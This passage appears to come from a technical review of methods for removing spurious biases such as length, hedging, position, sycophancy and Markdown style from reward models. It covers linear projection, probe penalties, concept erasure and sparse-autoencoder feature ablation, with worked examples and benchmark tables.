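The direction (0, 1) represents only length. Removing it subtracts half a point for each unit of length, so each response's score equals its quality. Response A then ranks first, and B and C tie.

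In practice the direction is an estimate. If the verbose answers used to find it were also more complete, averaging three units more quality and four more length than the concise ones, the difference of means would be (3, 4), which rescales to the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). For this direction $w^\top p$ is 1, and the readings of A and B are 5 and 2. The edit subtracts those readings, leaving A with a reward of 0 and B with 0.5. The worse response now scores higher, although the original reward model ordered the pair correctly.

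In the effective weights, quality counts for less than half as much as before, and length now lowers the score instead of raising it. The edit overcorrected for length even though it removed exactly the component along its direction. When the direction is contaminated, as it is here, a partial edit can work better than a complete one. At half strength, the same edit leaves weights of (0.7, 0.1) and puts A first again.

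Projecting out Fein and colleagues' directions lowered the reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than one point, so the directions do not seem contaminated enough to seriously damage the models.

### Length

Fein and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one on grade-school math problems. They tested the correct answer first in its concise form and then in a verbose rewrite. The table gives the accuracies before and after they removed the length direction.

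| Model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8% | 83.7 → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9% | 67.5 → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5% | 71.0 → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9% | 56.2 → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3% | 67.7 → 69.8% |

The four newer models penalised verbosity. AllenAI-Llama-8B was right 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% when it was verbose. Developers had trained these models to avoid a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that the training overcorrected. For such a model $w^\top p$ is negative, so the edit raises the scores of verbose answers. It cut AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy gap from 25 points to about 6, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 14 to 3. Skywork-Llama-8B started with the smallest gap, and its two-point improvement was not statistically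 significant.

Accuracy on concise correct answers hardly changed. The penalty formula would predict this if the incorrect answers were concise too, because the two readings would then be similar and the penalties would nearly cancel. DeBERTa's results also suggest that the incorrect answers were concise, since a model with a strong preference for length would have scored far below 50% if they had been longer than the correct ones.

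The edit lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose correct answers from 83.7% to 46.6%. Before the edit, its accuracy on concise correct answers was already 49.5%, about chance, so it could not tell right from wrong solutions to these problems. It had done well in the verbose condition only because the correct answer was the longer one. The edit worked as intended by removing this shortcut, but someone who looked only at the drop in accuracy would have rejected it.

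The direction came entirely from mathematics solutions, so Fein and colleagues also checked its effect on the varied responses in RewardBench 2. For DeBERTa, the Spearman (rank) correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, and scores dropped more the longer the response was. The direction therefore transferred well to these responses for DeBERTa, the model with the classic bias toward length.

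The check is harder to interpret for the other four models. Their scores already correlated positively with length on RewardBench 2, at 0.27 to 0.47, and the edit raised all four correlations slightly. The largest increase, from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, was the only significant one. Fein and colleagues interpret this as the edit partly undoing an overcorrection. That is consistent with the mathematics results, but a positive correlation alone does not show that long responses were underrated. A model can penalise padding in a solved problem and still score long answers to open questions higher because they contain more information. The length direction represents padding in correct solutions, which is only one way for a response to be long.

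### Hedging

For hedging, Fein and colleagues compared short, direct answers with versions that express uncertainty. The questions came from four sets: GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of the GSM8K mathematics problems; MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects; PlausibleQA, whose wrong answers are chosen to be believable; and BigBench, a mixture of tasks.

A good reward model should prefer the hedged version of a wrong answer to the confident version, because it misleads less. It should also prefer a hedged correct answer to a confident wrong one. Before the edit, most of the models did neither reliably. Skywork-Llama-8B often rewarded confidence over correctness. In the mathematics comparisons, it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 0.7% of the time, and it preferred a hedged correct answer to a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

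The averages over the four sets, in percent, show how far removing the hedging direction changed this.

| Model | Wrong answer: hedged over direct | Hedged correct over direct wrong | Correct answer: direct over hedged, question the model gets right | Correct answer: direct over hedged, question the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34 → 46 | 40 → 49 | 70 → 59 | 54 → 40 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5 → 60 | 28 → 60 | 99 → 63 | 91 → 39 |
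| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13 → 64 | 53 → 74 | 97 → 68 | 92 → 48 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26 → 70 | 52 → 75 | 95 → 72 | 74 → 33 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5 → 60 | 46 → 72 | 98 → 65 | 94 → 39 |

All four newer models improve by a large margin. They now score a hedged correct answer higher than a direct wrong one in 60% to 75% of comparisons, and they score the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the direct version more than half the time. DeBERTa is again near 50%, which fits its lack of skill on these questions.

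The edit makes reward models worse at penalizing unnecessary hedging. When a reward model can identify the correct answer, it should prefer that answer without the hedge. Skywork-Llama-8B did so 98% of the time before the edit and 65% afterwards, and the other newer models lost between 23 and 36 points. A policy trained against such a reward model would have less incentive to give correct answers without hedging. The loss occurs because the coefficient $w^\top p$ in the penalty formula is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so the edit cannot remove the penalty on honest uncertainty while keeping the penalty on needless hedging.

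After the edit, a model's preference for direct over hedged answers depends more on whether it knows the answer. Before the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of a correct answer 98% of the time on questions it got right and 94% of the time on questions it got wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 65% and 39%. The gap widened in all five models. A uniform preference for confidence had been hiding a weaker preference for hedging where the model was likely to be wrong, and removing it let the weaker preference affect the ranking.

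RewardBench 2 can test whether the hedging direction represents more than its template's opening phrase, because the benchmark's responses follow no such template. Fein and colleagues took the 257 cases in which the edit changed which response a model preferred. They had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10, without knowing which one the edit favoured. The average rating was 2.40 for the responses preferred before the edit and 3.29 for those preferred after it. This difference is modest but very unlikely to be chance, so the direction represents more than the phrase. The ratings don't measure whether the responses that hedge more are better.

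### Position

Fein and colleagues measured position bias by putting the correct answer in each position in turn and recording the reward model's accuracy. An unbiased model would be equally accurate wherever the answer appeared. For multiple-choice questions, they report the standard deviation of accuracy across positions A to D, and for free text, the gap in accuracy between listing the correct answer first and last.

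All five models were biased. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the other four tended to favour the first over the last.

The edit helped DeBERTa most. Its standard deviation in multiple choice fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points on GSM8K-MC and from 26.7 to 2.7 on PlausibleQA, and roughly halved on the other two sets. AllenAI-Llama-8B's standard deviation fell by one to three points on three sets but rose from 6.1 to 7.5 on BigBench. Skywork-Qwen-8B's fell on two sets, each time by less than three points. The standard deviations for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and Skywork-Llama-8B barely changed on any set, even though Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's was 17.2 points on GSM8K-MC.

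Results on free text were similarly uneven. DeBERTa's gap fell from 37.2 to 8.7 points on the mathematics problems, but only from 24.1 to 21.3 on BigBench. Most of Skywork-Llama-8B's bias on the mathematics problems remained, with the gap falling from 24.3 to 19.1. In a few cases the gap grew. For example, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's gap on MMLU rose from 3.3 to 5.5.

How easily a classifier can detect position in the hidden state does not predict these outcomes. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the best position classifier reached an AUC of 0.89, yet the edit hardly reduced the bias in multiple choice. For DeBERTa, the best classifier reached only 0.65, but the edit worked well. This is consistent with the formula, because the change in score depends on $w^\top p$ as well as on the reading. The bias may also arise earlier in the network, if the order of the options affects how well the network identifies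 the correct one. In that case, an edit at the last layer would not remove it.

The four multiple-choice directions each contrast one position with the other three. If all four positions have equally many examples, and each contrast averages over the other three, the four differences add up to zero, so the first three determine the fourth. After Gram-Schmidt removes the first three components from the fourth, only sampling noise remains, and rescaling turns that noise into a unit direction. Removing one random direction among thousands usually does little harm, but it doesn't reduce position bias, so three directions would be enough.

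### Stated confidence and the strength of the edit

The last test concerns answers that state their confidence as low, medium or high. A well-calibrated reward model would favour high confidence for correct answers and low confidence for incorrect ones. Fein and colleagues measure this with the Spearman correlation between stated confidence and correctness, which is zero if the two are unrelated. They expected a confidence direction might contain useful information as well as bias, so they tried several projection strengths.

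| Model | No edit | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | **0.386** | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | **0.146** | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | **0.332** | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | **0.353** | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | **0.037** |

Removing the whole component works best for the two Qwen-based models. It doubles the correlation of Skywork-Qwen-8B and makes that model the best calibrated of the five. For the two Llama-based models, the same edit cuts a fairly high correlation by more than half, while applying it at half strength preserves or improves the correlation. The confidence direction in these models apparently contains a good deal of information about correctness, as the contaminated direction did in the two-axis example.

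At $\alpha = 1.5$ the correlation is close to zero in nearly every model. At this setting, the edited score depends on the reading with the opposite sign and half the original strength. A reward model that had favoured high confidence for almost every answer might now favour low confidence for almost every answer, so its choice would be nearly the same whether or not the answer was correct. This would also explain why the correlation can rise and then collapse even though the score changes steadily with $\alpha$. The edit helps at values of $\alpha$ where the general preference for or against confidence is weak enough that other evidence in the hidden state determines the choice.

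Fein and colleagues report that a suitable strength gives a significant increase for each model, but only the two Qwen-based models and AllenAI-Llama-8B improve convincingly. Skywork-Llama-8B gains 0.003, with an uncertainty of 0.009 on each figure, which is no measurable gain. DeBERTa's increase is larger than its margin of error, but the model still has almost no calibration.

The best strengths in the table are the best on the examples used to compute the correlations, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. A developer using the method would have to choose $\alpha$ separately for each reward model, using answers already marked as correct or incorrect, and then confirm the choice on new ones. That takes less data than retraining, but more than the paired responses that define the direction.

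## Agreement with the user and other cues that one direction does not capture

A reward model's scores should rarely depend on an answer's length or its position in a list. Agreement with the user is harder to treat as spurious, because users are often right. When Fein and colleagues projected out a direction for agreement, their reward models favored agreeing with the user less often when the user was wrong, but also when the user was right. They therefore divide cues into two classes. Length, hedging and position are "low-complexity" because a single direction captures most of their effect. Agreement is "high-complexity", meaning that it depends on context and overlaps with signals the reward model needs. They put the writing styles of particular language models in the same class, having discovered that reward models are sensitive to them.

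### Right and wrong suggestions from the user

Sycophancy means tending to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Fein and colleagues tested agreement on the four question sets they had used for hedging. For each reward model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest without any hint. This filter matters because deferring to the user could be reasonable if the model could not identify the correct answer. They then had the user suggest a right or wrong answer and recorded how often the reward model preferred the suggested answer.

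When the user suggests a wrong answer, the ideal rate of agreement is 0%. Skywork-Qwen-8B came closest at 23.7%, followed by Skywork-Llama-8B at 30.8%, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B at 43.1%, AllenAI-Llama-8B at 58.3% and DeBERTa at 63.3%. When the user suggests the right answer, the ideal is 100%, and the four newer models reached 84% to 99.6%. DeBERTa reached only 60.2%, so it often switched away from a correct answer that the user had just endorsed. Its choices seem to shift with almost any change to the prompt, so its 63.3% agreement with wrong suggestions is probably not all deference.

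To edit the reward model, Fein and colleagues computed a direction from pairs in which the user suggests an answer and the response either repeats it or gives another one, then projected this direction out at full strength. The table gives average rates of agreement over the four question sets. Its right-hand column covers questions that the reward model gets wrong unaided.

| Model | Wrong suggestion, model knows the answer | Right suggestion, model does not know the answer |
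|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67 → 64% | 44 → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46 → 35% | 47 → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26 → 18% | 44 → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52 → 50% | 82 → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29 → 24% | 39 → 27% |

Harmful agreement fell by 2 to 11 points and helpful agreement by 13 to 54. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as useful signals.

The loss of helpful agreement is weaker evidence for this than it looks. On these questions, the reward model prefers a wrong answer when there is no suggestion. If suggestions had no influence, it would keep that wrong answer, and its rate of helpful agreement would be close to zero. Any edit that removes their influence must therefore lower this rate, even if it has no other effect. Ideally, a reward model would give weight to a suggestion mainly when it is unsure of the answer. The projection can't do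 this, because its penalty on agreement does not depend on the model's certainty.

The results for AllenAI-Llama-8B on the mathematics questions are better evidence of overlap. The edit cut the model's agreement with right suggestions from 96.3% to 27.6% but raised its agreement with wrong ones from 75.6% to 88.7%. Removing a direction that represented only agreement should have moved both rates the same way, so this direction probably also carried information about which answer was correct.

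### Subtracting the output of a sycophancy probe

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had more success with a similar correction. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input, to recognise sycophantic responses inside a reward model. They then subtracted its output $s$ from the reward:

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

The researchers choose $\lambda$, whereas in a projection the score head's weights fix the size of the penalty.

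Papadatos and Freedman trained the probe on four-fifths of 398 labelled examples and tested it on the rest. The examples included opinion questions, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, open-ended questions and comments on poems. Training on the opinion questions alone would have taught the probe to treat all agreement as sycophantic. The film reviews have right answers, so the researchers could label agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. They took the activations from layer 16, where the probe classified 94% of the test examples correctly.

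To set the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, the researchers scored 32 comments on each of a set of poems and chose the value that made the typical spread of the penalty 0.75 times that of the reward. If rewards had a standard deviation of 1 and probe outputs had a standard deviation of 2.5, $\lambda$ would be 0.3. A comment that the probe rated two standard deviations more sycophantic than another would then lose 1.5 points relative to it, enough to reverse many rankings.

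The test used best-of-N selection, in which a language model, OpenChat-3.5, wrote up to 32 comments on a poem and the reward model picked one. The user said they liked the poem, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 then judged whether the comment for a user with an opinion was more positive than the comment for a user without one. The measure of sycophancy is the gap between how often this was true for users who liked the poem and how often it was true for users who disliked it. For one chat model, Starling-LM, the percentages were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points.

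With UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, the gap over 300 poems widened as N grew, but it narrowed with the penalty. The smaller Starling-RM gave a less telling result on 100 poems, because selecting with its original scores already narrowed the gap and the penalty narrowed it further.

Papadatos and Freedman did not measure the quality of the selected comments. In their training examples about poems, the sycophantic comment echoes the user's opinion and the other is neutral, so the probe may partly detect a neutral tone. Selecting a bland comment for every poem would also close the gap.

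### Whether the two results conflict

The findings are compatible. Fein and colleagues' edit also reduced agreement with wrong suggestions on average, so it would have passed a test that measured only that. The poem test cannot measure helpful agreement, because a poem has no correct answer for the user to suggest.

The size of the correction differs too. A full-strength projection only removes the score head's dependence on one direction, while a large enough $\lambda$ can turn a reward for agreement into a penalty and so outweigh a preference for agreement that affects the score in other ways. UltraRM and Starling-RM are also older models, built on Llama 2.

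The most interesting differences are in the labels and the layer. Fein and colleagues contrasted agreement with disagreement at the final layer, whereas Papadatos and Freedman contrasted sycophantic responses with all others, including justified agreement, at a layer halfway through the network. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, suggest why these differences could matter. They studied ordinary language models on arithmetic and simple facts, using only questions the model could answer, and computed one direction for agreement with false claims and another for agreement with true ones.

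In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, which makes the directions nearly perpendicular. From layer 30 they became somewhat more similar again. Adding the direction for false agreement to the hidden states changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 points on average across layers, while the largest change in any other behaviour averaged 1.0 point. The effect was less selective on a harder set of questions about common misconceptions. The geometry was similar in Llama-3.1-8B, on which two of Fein and colleagues' reward models are built.

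If reward models keep this structure, a correction in the middle layers could lower agreement with false claims without changing agreement with true ones. One could test this by applying such a correction to Fein and colleagues' questions and counting both kinds of agreement. The correction could help only where the network encodes the correct answer.

### Sensitivity to model style

The other high-complexity cue is how typical a response is of one particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured this with ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each model $m$, they calculated how probable it found a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and compared this with the median of the other nine:

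$$\Delta_m(x,y) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{bytes}(y)} - \underset{k \neq m}{\mathrm{median}}\; \frac{\log P_k(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{bytes}(y)}$$

Dividing by the number of bytes makes models comparable even though they split text into different tokens. Subtracting the median removes the effect of how ordinary the text is for any model. A positive $\Delta_m$ therefore means that the response is unusually probable under model $m$ compared with other models. Fein and colleagues correlated $\Delta_m$ with the reward over 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts from real users.

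The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each of the five reward models, but some individual correlations were much larger. All five gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, and DeBERTa gave lower scores to text typical of Gemma-2-9B, with a correlation of −0.23. The square of a correlation roughly measures how much of the variation in reward ranks is associated with style, which is 1% for a correlation of 0.1 and about 14% for 0.37.

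Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to favour familiar phrasing because language models helped write their preference data. However, their measure does not hold quality constant, so a response that is unusually typical of a fairly strong model may simply be better. The correlations also do not closely track model family. The reward models built on Llama also favour text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Skywork-Qwen-0.6B slightly penalises text typical of its own base model, Qwen3-0.6B. Shared training data or a shared signal of quality would fit this pattern better than a bias toward the base model's own style.

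Fein and colleagues did not report projecting out a style direction. They argue that a single linear correction cannot work because style is entangled with content and its sources vary with the prompt.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Research on concept erasure offers a way to test such claims because it shows what removing directions can achieve. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection, which trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, projects the classifier's direction out of the data, and repeats with a new classifier until no linear classifier beats guessing. On word vectors that leaned male or female, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still classified 85% of them correctly.

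A concept may take many rounds to remove even when a single projection would work about as well. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average vector. With two classes, projecting out the one direction between their averages makes those averages equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah et al., 2022) found that one such projection hid gender in word vectors about as well as the 35 rounds had.

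The iterative method can need more rounds because it removes the direction the classifier relies on instead. Suppose two classes differ by (3, 4) on average, but the second entry is so noisy that the classifier relies almost entirely on the first. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves a difference of 4 in the second entry, which the next classifier can use.

Belrose and colleagues' own method, LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the data. For two classes with difference of means $\delta$, overall mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it reduces to

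$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The edit still moves $h$ along $\delta$, but the covariance matrix determines how far. This preserves more of the variation along $\delta$ that is unrelated to the concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the vectors for short biographies, accuracy at predicting each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

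These guarantees suit a linear score head well because once the averages are equal, any linear score has the same average with and without the concept, at least on the examples used to compute the edit. Information that only a nonlinear network could recover can't make those average scores differ. Such information matters more for edits in earlier layers, since the layers that follow are nonlinear, and for DeBERTa's nonlinear head.

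Equal averages over a whole dataset can still hide differences within parts of it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this is unavoidable when the concept is correlated with the property that the data should preserve. Their work concerns image embeddings, but the argument carries over to agreement and correctness. Suppose that among correct answers, and separately among wrong ones, agreement makes no difference to the average edited state. Call these two averages $m_1$ and $m_0$. If a share $\pi_1$ of agreeing responses and a share $\pi_0$ of disagreeing responses are correct, then

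$$\bar h_{\text{agree}} - \bar h_{\text{disagree}} = (\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0)$$

Erasing agreement overall makes the left side zero. If users are usually right, $\pi_1$ exceeds $\pi_0$, so $m_1$ must equal $m_0$, and a linear head can no longer separate correct answers from wrong ones on average. The head can keep that ability only if agreement remains detectable within at least one of the two groups.

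A developer can avoid the dilemma by balancing the examples so that agreeing and disagreeing responses are equally often correct. He et al. instead remove the difference of means within each group. On chest X-rays, where a chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis, this recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE.

### Does complexity explain the failure?

Fein and colleagues used iterative projection to look for evidence of their two classes without relying on whether an edit had worked. They trained a classifier on each reward model's final hidden states, removed the classifier's direction from those states, and trained another. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five reward models. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

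| Contrast | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong or right suggestions | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

The clearest case is length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, where the classifier's score fell from 0.996 to 0.509. For length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the score fell only from 1.000 to 0.770, which Fein and colleagues attribute to the model encoding length along several directions. Part of the remaining signal could instead come from the mismatch between the classifier's direction and the difference of means. The projection still helped this model on verbose answers, so the edit can help even when one round leaves traces of the cue.

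The results do not clearly distinguish style from the low-complexity cues. The first classifiers for style are weaker, but removing one direction brings the classifier score to about 0.54 in four of the five models, much as it does for hedging and position.

The last row makes a different comparison from the others. The direction that Fein and colleagues projected out separates agreement from disagreement, whereas this classifier had to separate agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones. That amounts to recognising correct answers across unrelated questions. A reward model only has to rank answers to the same question, so it could do this well and still give a low AUC here. The row shows that the final layer has no strong, general direction for sycophantic agreement alone, but not that agreement itself takes many directions to represent.

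Fein and colleagues describe their taxonomy as an empirical record of which biases a simple linear correction works on. The label "high complexity" is helpful as a record that a correction failed, but it cannot then also explain the failure. They also suggest that corrections fail because cues overlap with quality and with one another, so suppressing one cue may redirect the bias, as Lamparth and colleagues argue.

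A simpler explanation accounts for much of the evidence. The projection gives a cue the same weight in every response. That works for padding in a solved mathematics problem, but the proper weight for agreement depends on whether the user is right. Hedging poses the same problem, yet it counts as low-complexity because removing its direction produced large gains. If this explanation is right, agreement needs a correction that depends on whether the answer is correct, and a direction that only separates agreement from disagreement cannot provide one.

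## Switching off sparse autoencoder features

A projection penalises a cue by the same rule in every response. Switching off a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature is more selective, because it affects only the tokens on which that feature is active. SteerRM, released by Sun and colleagues in March 2026, switches off SAE features to reduce reward models' preference for Markdown. It edits activations in the first few layers, so unlike a projection at the final hidden state, it changes the input to every later layer.

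### Encoding, zeroing and decoding

SteerRM starts from the ten features that respond most strongly and steadily to Markdown in paired responses. They usually lie in three to five layers. In each of those layers, scoring a response takes four extra steps:

1. A hook, which is a piece of code that runs when a layer finishes, intercepts the hidden states.
2. The SAE's encoder turns each token's hidden state $h$ into feature activations $z$.
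3. The hook sets the activations of the chosen features to zero.
4. The decoder turns the remaining activations back into a hidden state, which replaces the original.

Special tokens keep their original states. The rest of the network then runs as usual. The extra steps add about 10 to 15% overhead to scoring.

If $S$ is the set of chosen features in a layer, the new hidden state is

$$h' = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{j \notin S} z_j d_j = h - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j - e, \qquad e = h - \hat h$$

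The sum over $S$ removes the chosen features and is zero on any token where none of them is active. The last term, $e$, is the reconstruction error, the part of the hidden state that the SAE cannot reproduce. SteerRM removes this error from every ordinary token, with or without Markdown.

Suppose a hidden state is (4, 2.5) and has two active features: a Markdown feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 2, and another feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 3. With no constant term, the SAE reconstructs the state as (3.8, 2.4), leaving an error of (0.2, 0.1). Setting the Markdown feature to zero and decoding gives (1.8, 2.4). A plain-text token at (2, 2.5), with only the second feature active, again at 3, also becomes (1.8, 2.4), even though its Markdown feature was already zero.

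### The effect of reconstruction error

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) avoids this side effect by computing $e$ before the edit and adding it back after decoding. In the example, the Markdown token would become (2, 2.5) and the plain-text token would not change. Sun and colleagues leave the error out to keep the edited state within the range that the SAE has learned to represent, but this may discard information the reward model uses. Their SAEs come from the base language model, so anything that reward training added to these layers is especially likely to end up in $e$.

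Reconstructing a single early layer changed scores by around a point. The full edit reconstructs several layers, and each later SAE encodes states that an earlier one has already altered. Sun and colleagues do not report RM-Bench scores for reconstruction without zeroing, or for zeroing random features. These controls could separate the effect of reconstruction from the effect of zeroing the chosen features.

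Their runs with features found from fewer response pairs give partial evidence about the effect of reconstruction alone. Switching off the set found with 100 pairs, which includes six of the default ten features, changed a Skywork reward model's accuracy by less than a point on RM-Bench's Easy and Normal splits and barely helped on Hard. That run also included reconstruction, so if it covered about as many layers as the default edit, reconstruction alone has little effect on accuracy. Most of the default edit's effect would then come from the four features missing from the 100-pair set. Switching off a poorly chosen set can do more harm than good. The set found with 50 pairs lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on Easy and 4.6 on Normal, and raised it by only 0.8 on Hard.

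### Results on RM-Bench

The main test covers six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. Skywork-Reward predates the Skywork models in the projection experiments. QRM and URM build on Skywork reward models but combine scores for several attributes. An edit in the early layers can handle this without any change. AllenAI-Llama-8B is the model that Fein and colleagues edited, and AllenAI-Base is its counterpart without instruction tuning. The sixth is the reward model from Tulu 3, an open training project. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the edit.

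| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| AllenAI-Base | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
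| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

On average, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points, Easy fell by 5.1 and Normal fell by 1.0. The gap between Easy and Hard narrowed from 41.9 points to 29.5, so the edit removed about 30% of the measured effect of style.

Part of the remaining gap is not due to Markdown. One of the three comparisons in the Hard split is between a concise correct answer and a detailed wrong one, both in plain text. If the edit had no effect on that comparison, the average gain on the other two would be about 11 points. Sun and colleagues do not report the three comparisons separately, so their results do not rule out that the edit also reduced a preference for length.

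As Sun and colleagues increased the number of features switched off in Skywork-Reward from 5 to 50, Easy and Hard accuracy moved closer together, while Normal accuracy stayed between 74.0% and 74.9%. Overall accuracy peaked at about 72.1% with 30 features; their default was ten. Features found from 500 pairs of RM-Bench's own responses also did better than the default set, raising Hard accuracy to 60.5%, but that search used the same texts as the test.

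### Why Easy accuracy should fall

A simple model explains the opposite movements of Easy and Hard. Let $q$ be the correct response's lead in score when both responses have the same style, and let $s$ be the bonus for the more elaborate style. The reward model then ranks a pair correctly when

$$\text{Easy: } q + s > 0, \qquad \text{Normal: } q > 0, \qquad \text{Hard: } q - s > 0$$

Shrinking $s$ makes Easy pairs harder and Hard pairs easier. In the Easy pairs that the reward model now gets wrong, it scored the wrong answer's content higher, but the style bonus had offset this error.

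If ten pairs have $q$ values of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5, 3 and 4, a reward model with a style bonus of 2 gets nine right on Easy, seven on Normal and three on Hard. Lowering the bonus to 1 changes these counts to eight, seven and six. Hard gains more than Easy loses because the reward model is better than chance, so more pairs have a moderately positive $q$ than a moderately negative one. The same reasoning would explain why the six real models gained 7.3 points on Hard and lost only 5.1 on Easy.

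In the Normal split the bonus cancels, so a change in $s$ alone cannot affect accuracy. A fall there suggests that the edit has damaged the reward model's assessment of content. Normal accuracy fell in all six models, though only by one point on average. Accuracy on safety prompts, averaged over the three splits, also fell in all six, by 0.8 points on average. These losses may be because some features carry more than formatting, or because of reconstruction error.

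However, the styles in the Normal split do not match exactly. For the chat prompts in Liu and colleagues' RM-Bench, the detailed plain-text answers average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong. Removing a preference for longer answers could therefore raise Normal accuracy slightly and hide a small loss in the reward model's ability to judge content.

The reward models did not gain on Hard simply by starting to favour plain text, because the average sum of their Easy and Hard accuracies also rose. A reward model that scored responses only on style would favour the elaborate response equally often in both splits. That choice is correct on Easy and wrong on Hard, so the two accuracies would add up to 100 whichever style it favoured. Anything above 100 comes from content. After the edit, the sum rose from 136.2 to 140.4 for Skywork-Reward and from 134.3 to 136.5 on average across the six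 models.

### Another architecture and another cue

SteerRM needs an SAE that fits the reward model, and few model families have a full public set of SAEs. Gemma does, so Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure on a reward model built on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8%, Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 83.3%, and Normal accuracy barely changed, from 68.2% to 68.1%. The Llama models showed the same pattern, so the method does not depend on their architecture.

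In a second test, on politeness, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 plain-text mathematics and coding pairs from RM-Bench. This lowered Skywork-Reward's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. They then used new paired responses to find politeness features. Switching these features off raised accuracy on the altered pairs to 66.0%.

With the polite phrases added, the reward model ranked nine fewer of the 200 pairs correctly, and the edit regained ten. The edited model's accuracy on the original pairs is missing, so some of the recovery could come from an unrelated change in its rankings. The test also cannot detect overcorrection, because only the wrong answers contain the added phrases and a reward model that penalised politeness would also do well. The edited model's accuracy is close to the original 65.5%, which is consistent with a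 neutral reward model, but adding the phrases to the correct answers would test this more directly.

### Using one model's features on another

All six Llama-based models share an architecture, and SteerRM uses the same SAEs for each, so features found in one model can be switched off in the others. Sun and colleagues did this with the ten features they found in Skywork-Reward. The table gives accuracy on Easy, Normal and Hard, in that order.

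| Model | No edit | Its own features | Skywork-Reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRM | 87.8 / 73.4 / 47.5 | 81.1 / 71.2 / 54.9 | 75.9 / 70.0 / 56.1 |
| URM | 83.9 / 73.7 / 53.7 | 78.3 / 73.0 / 61.0 | 72.7 / 72.6 / 67.9 |
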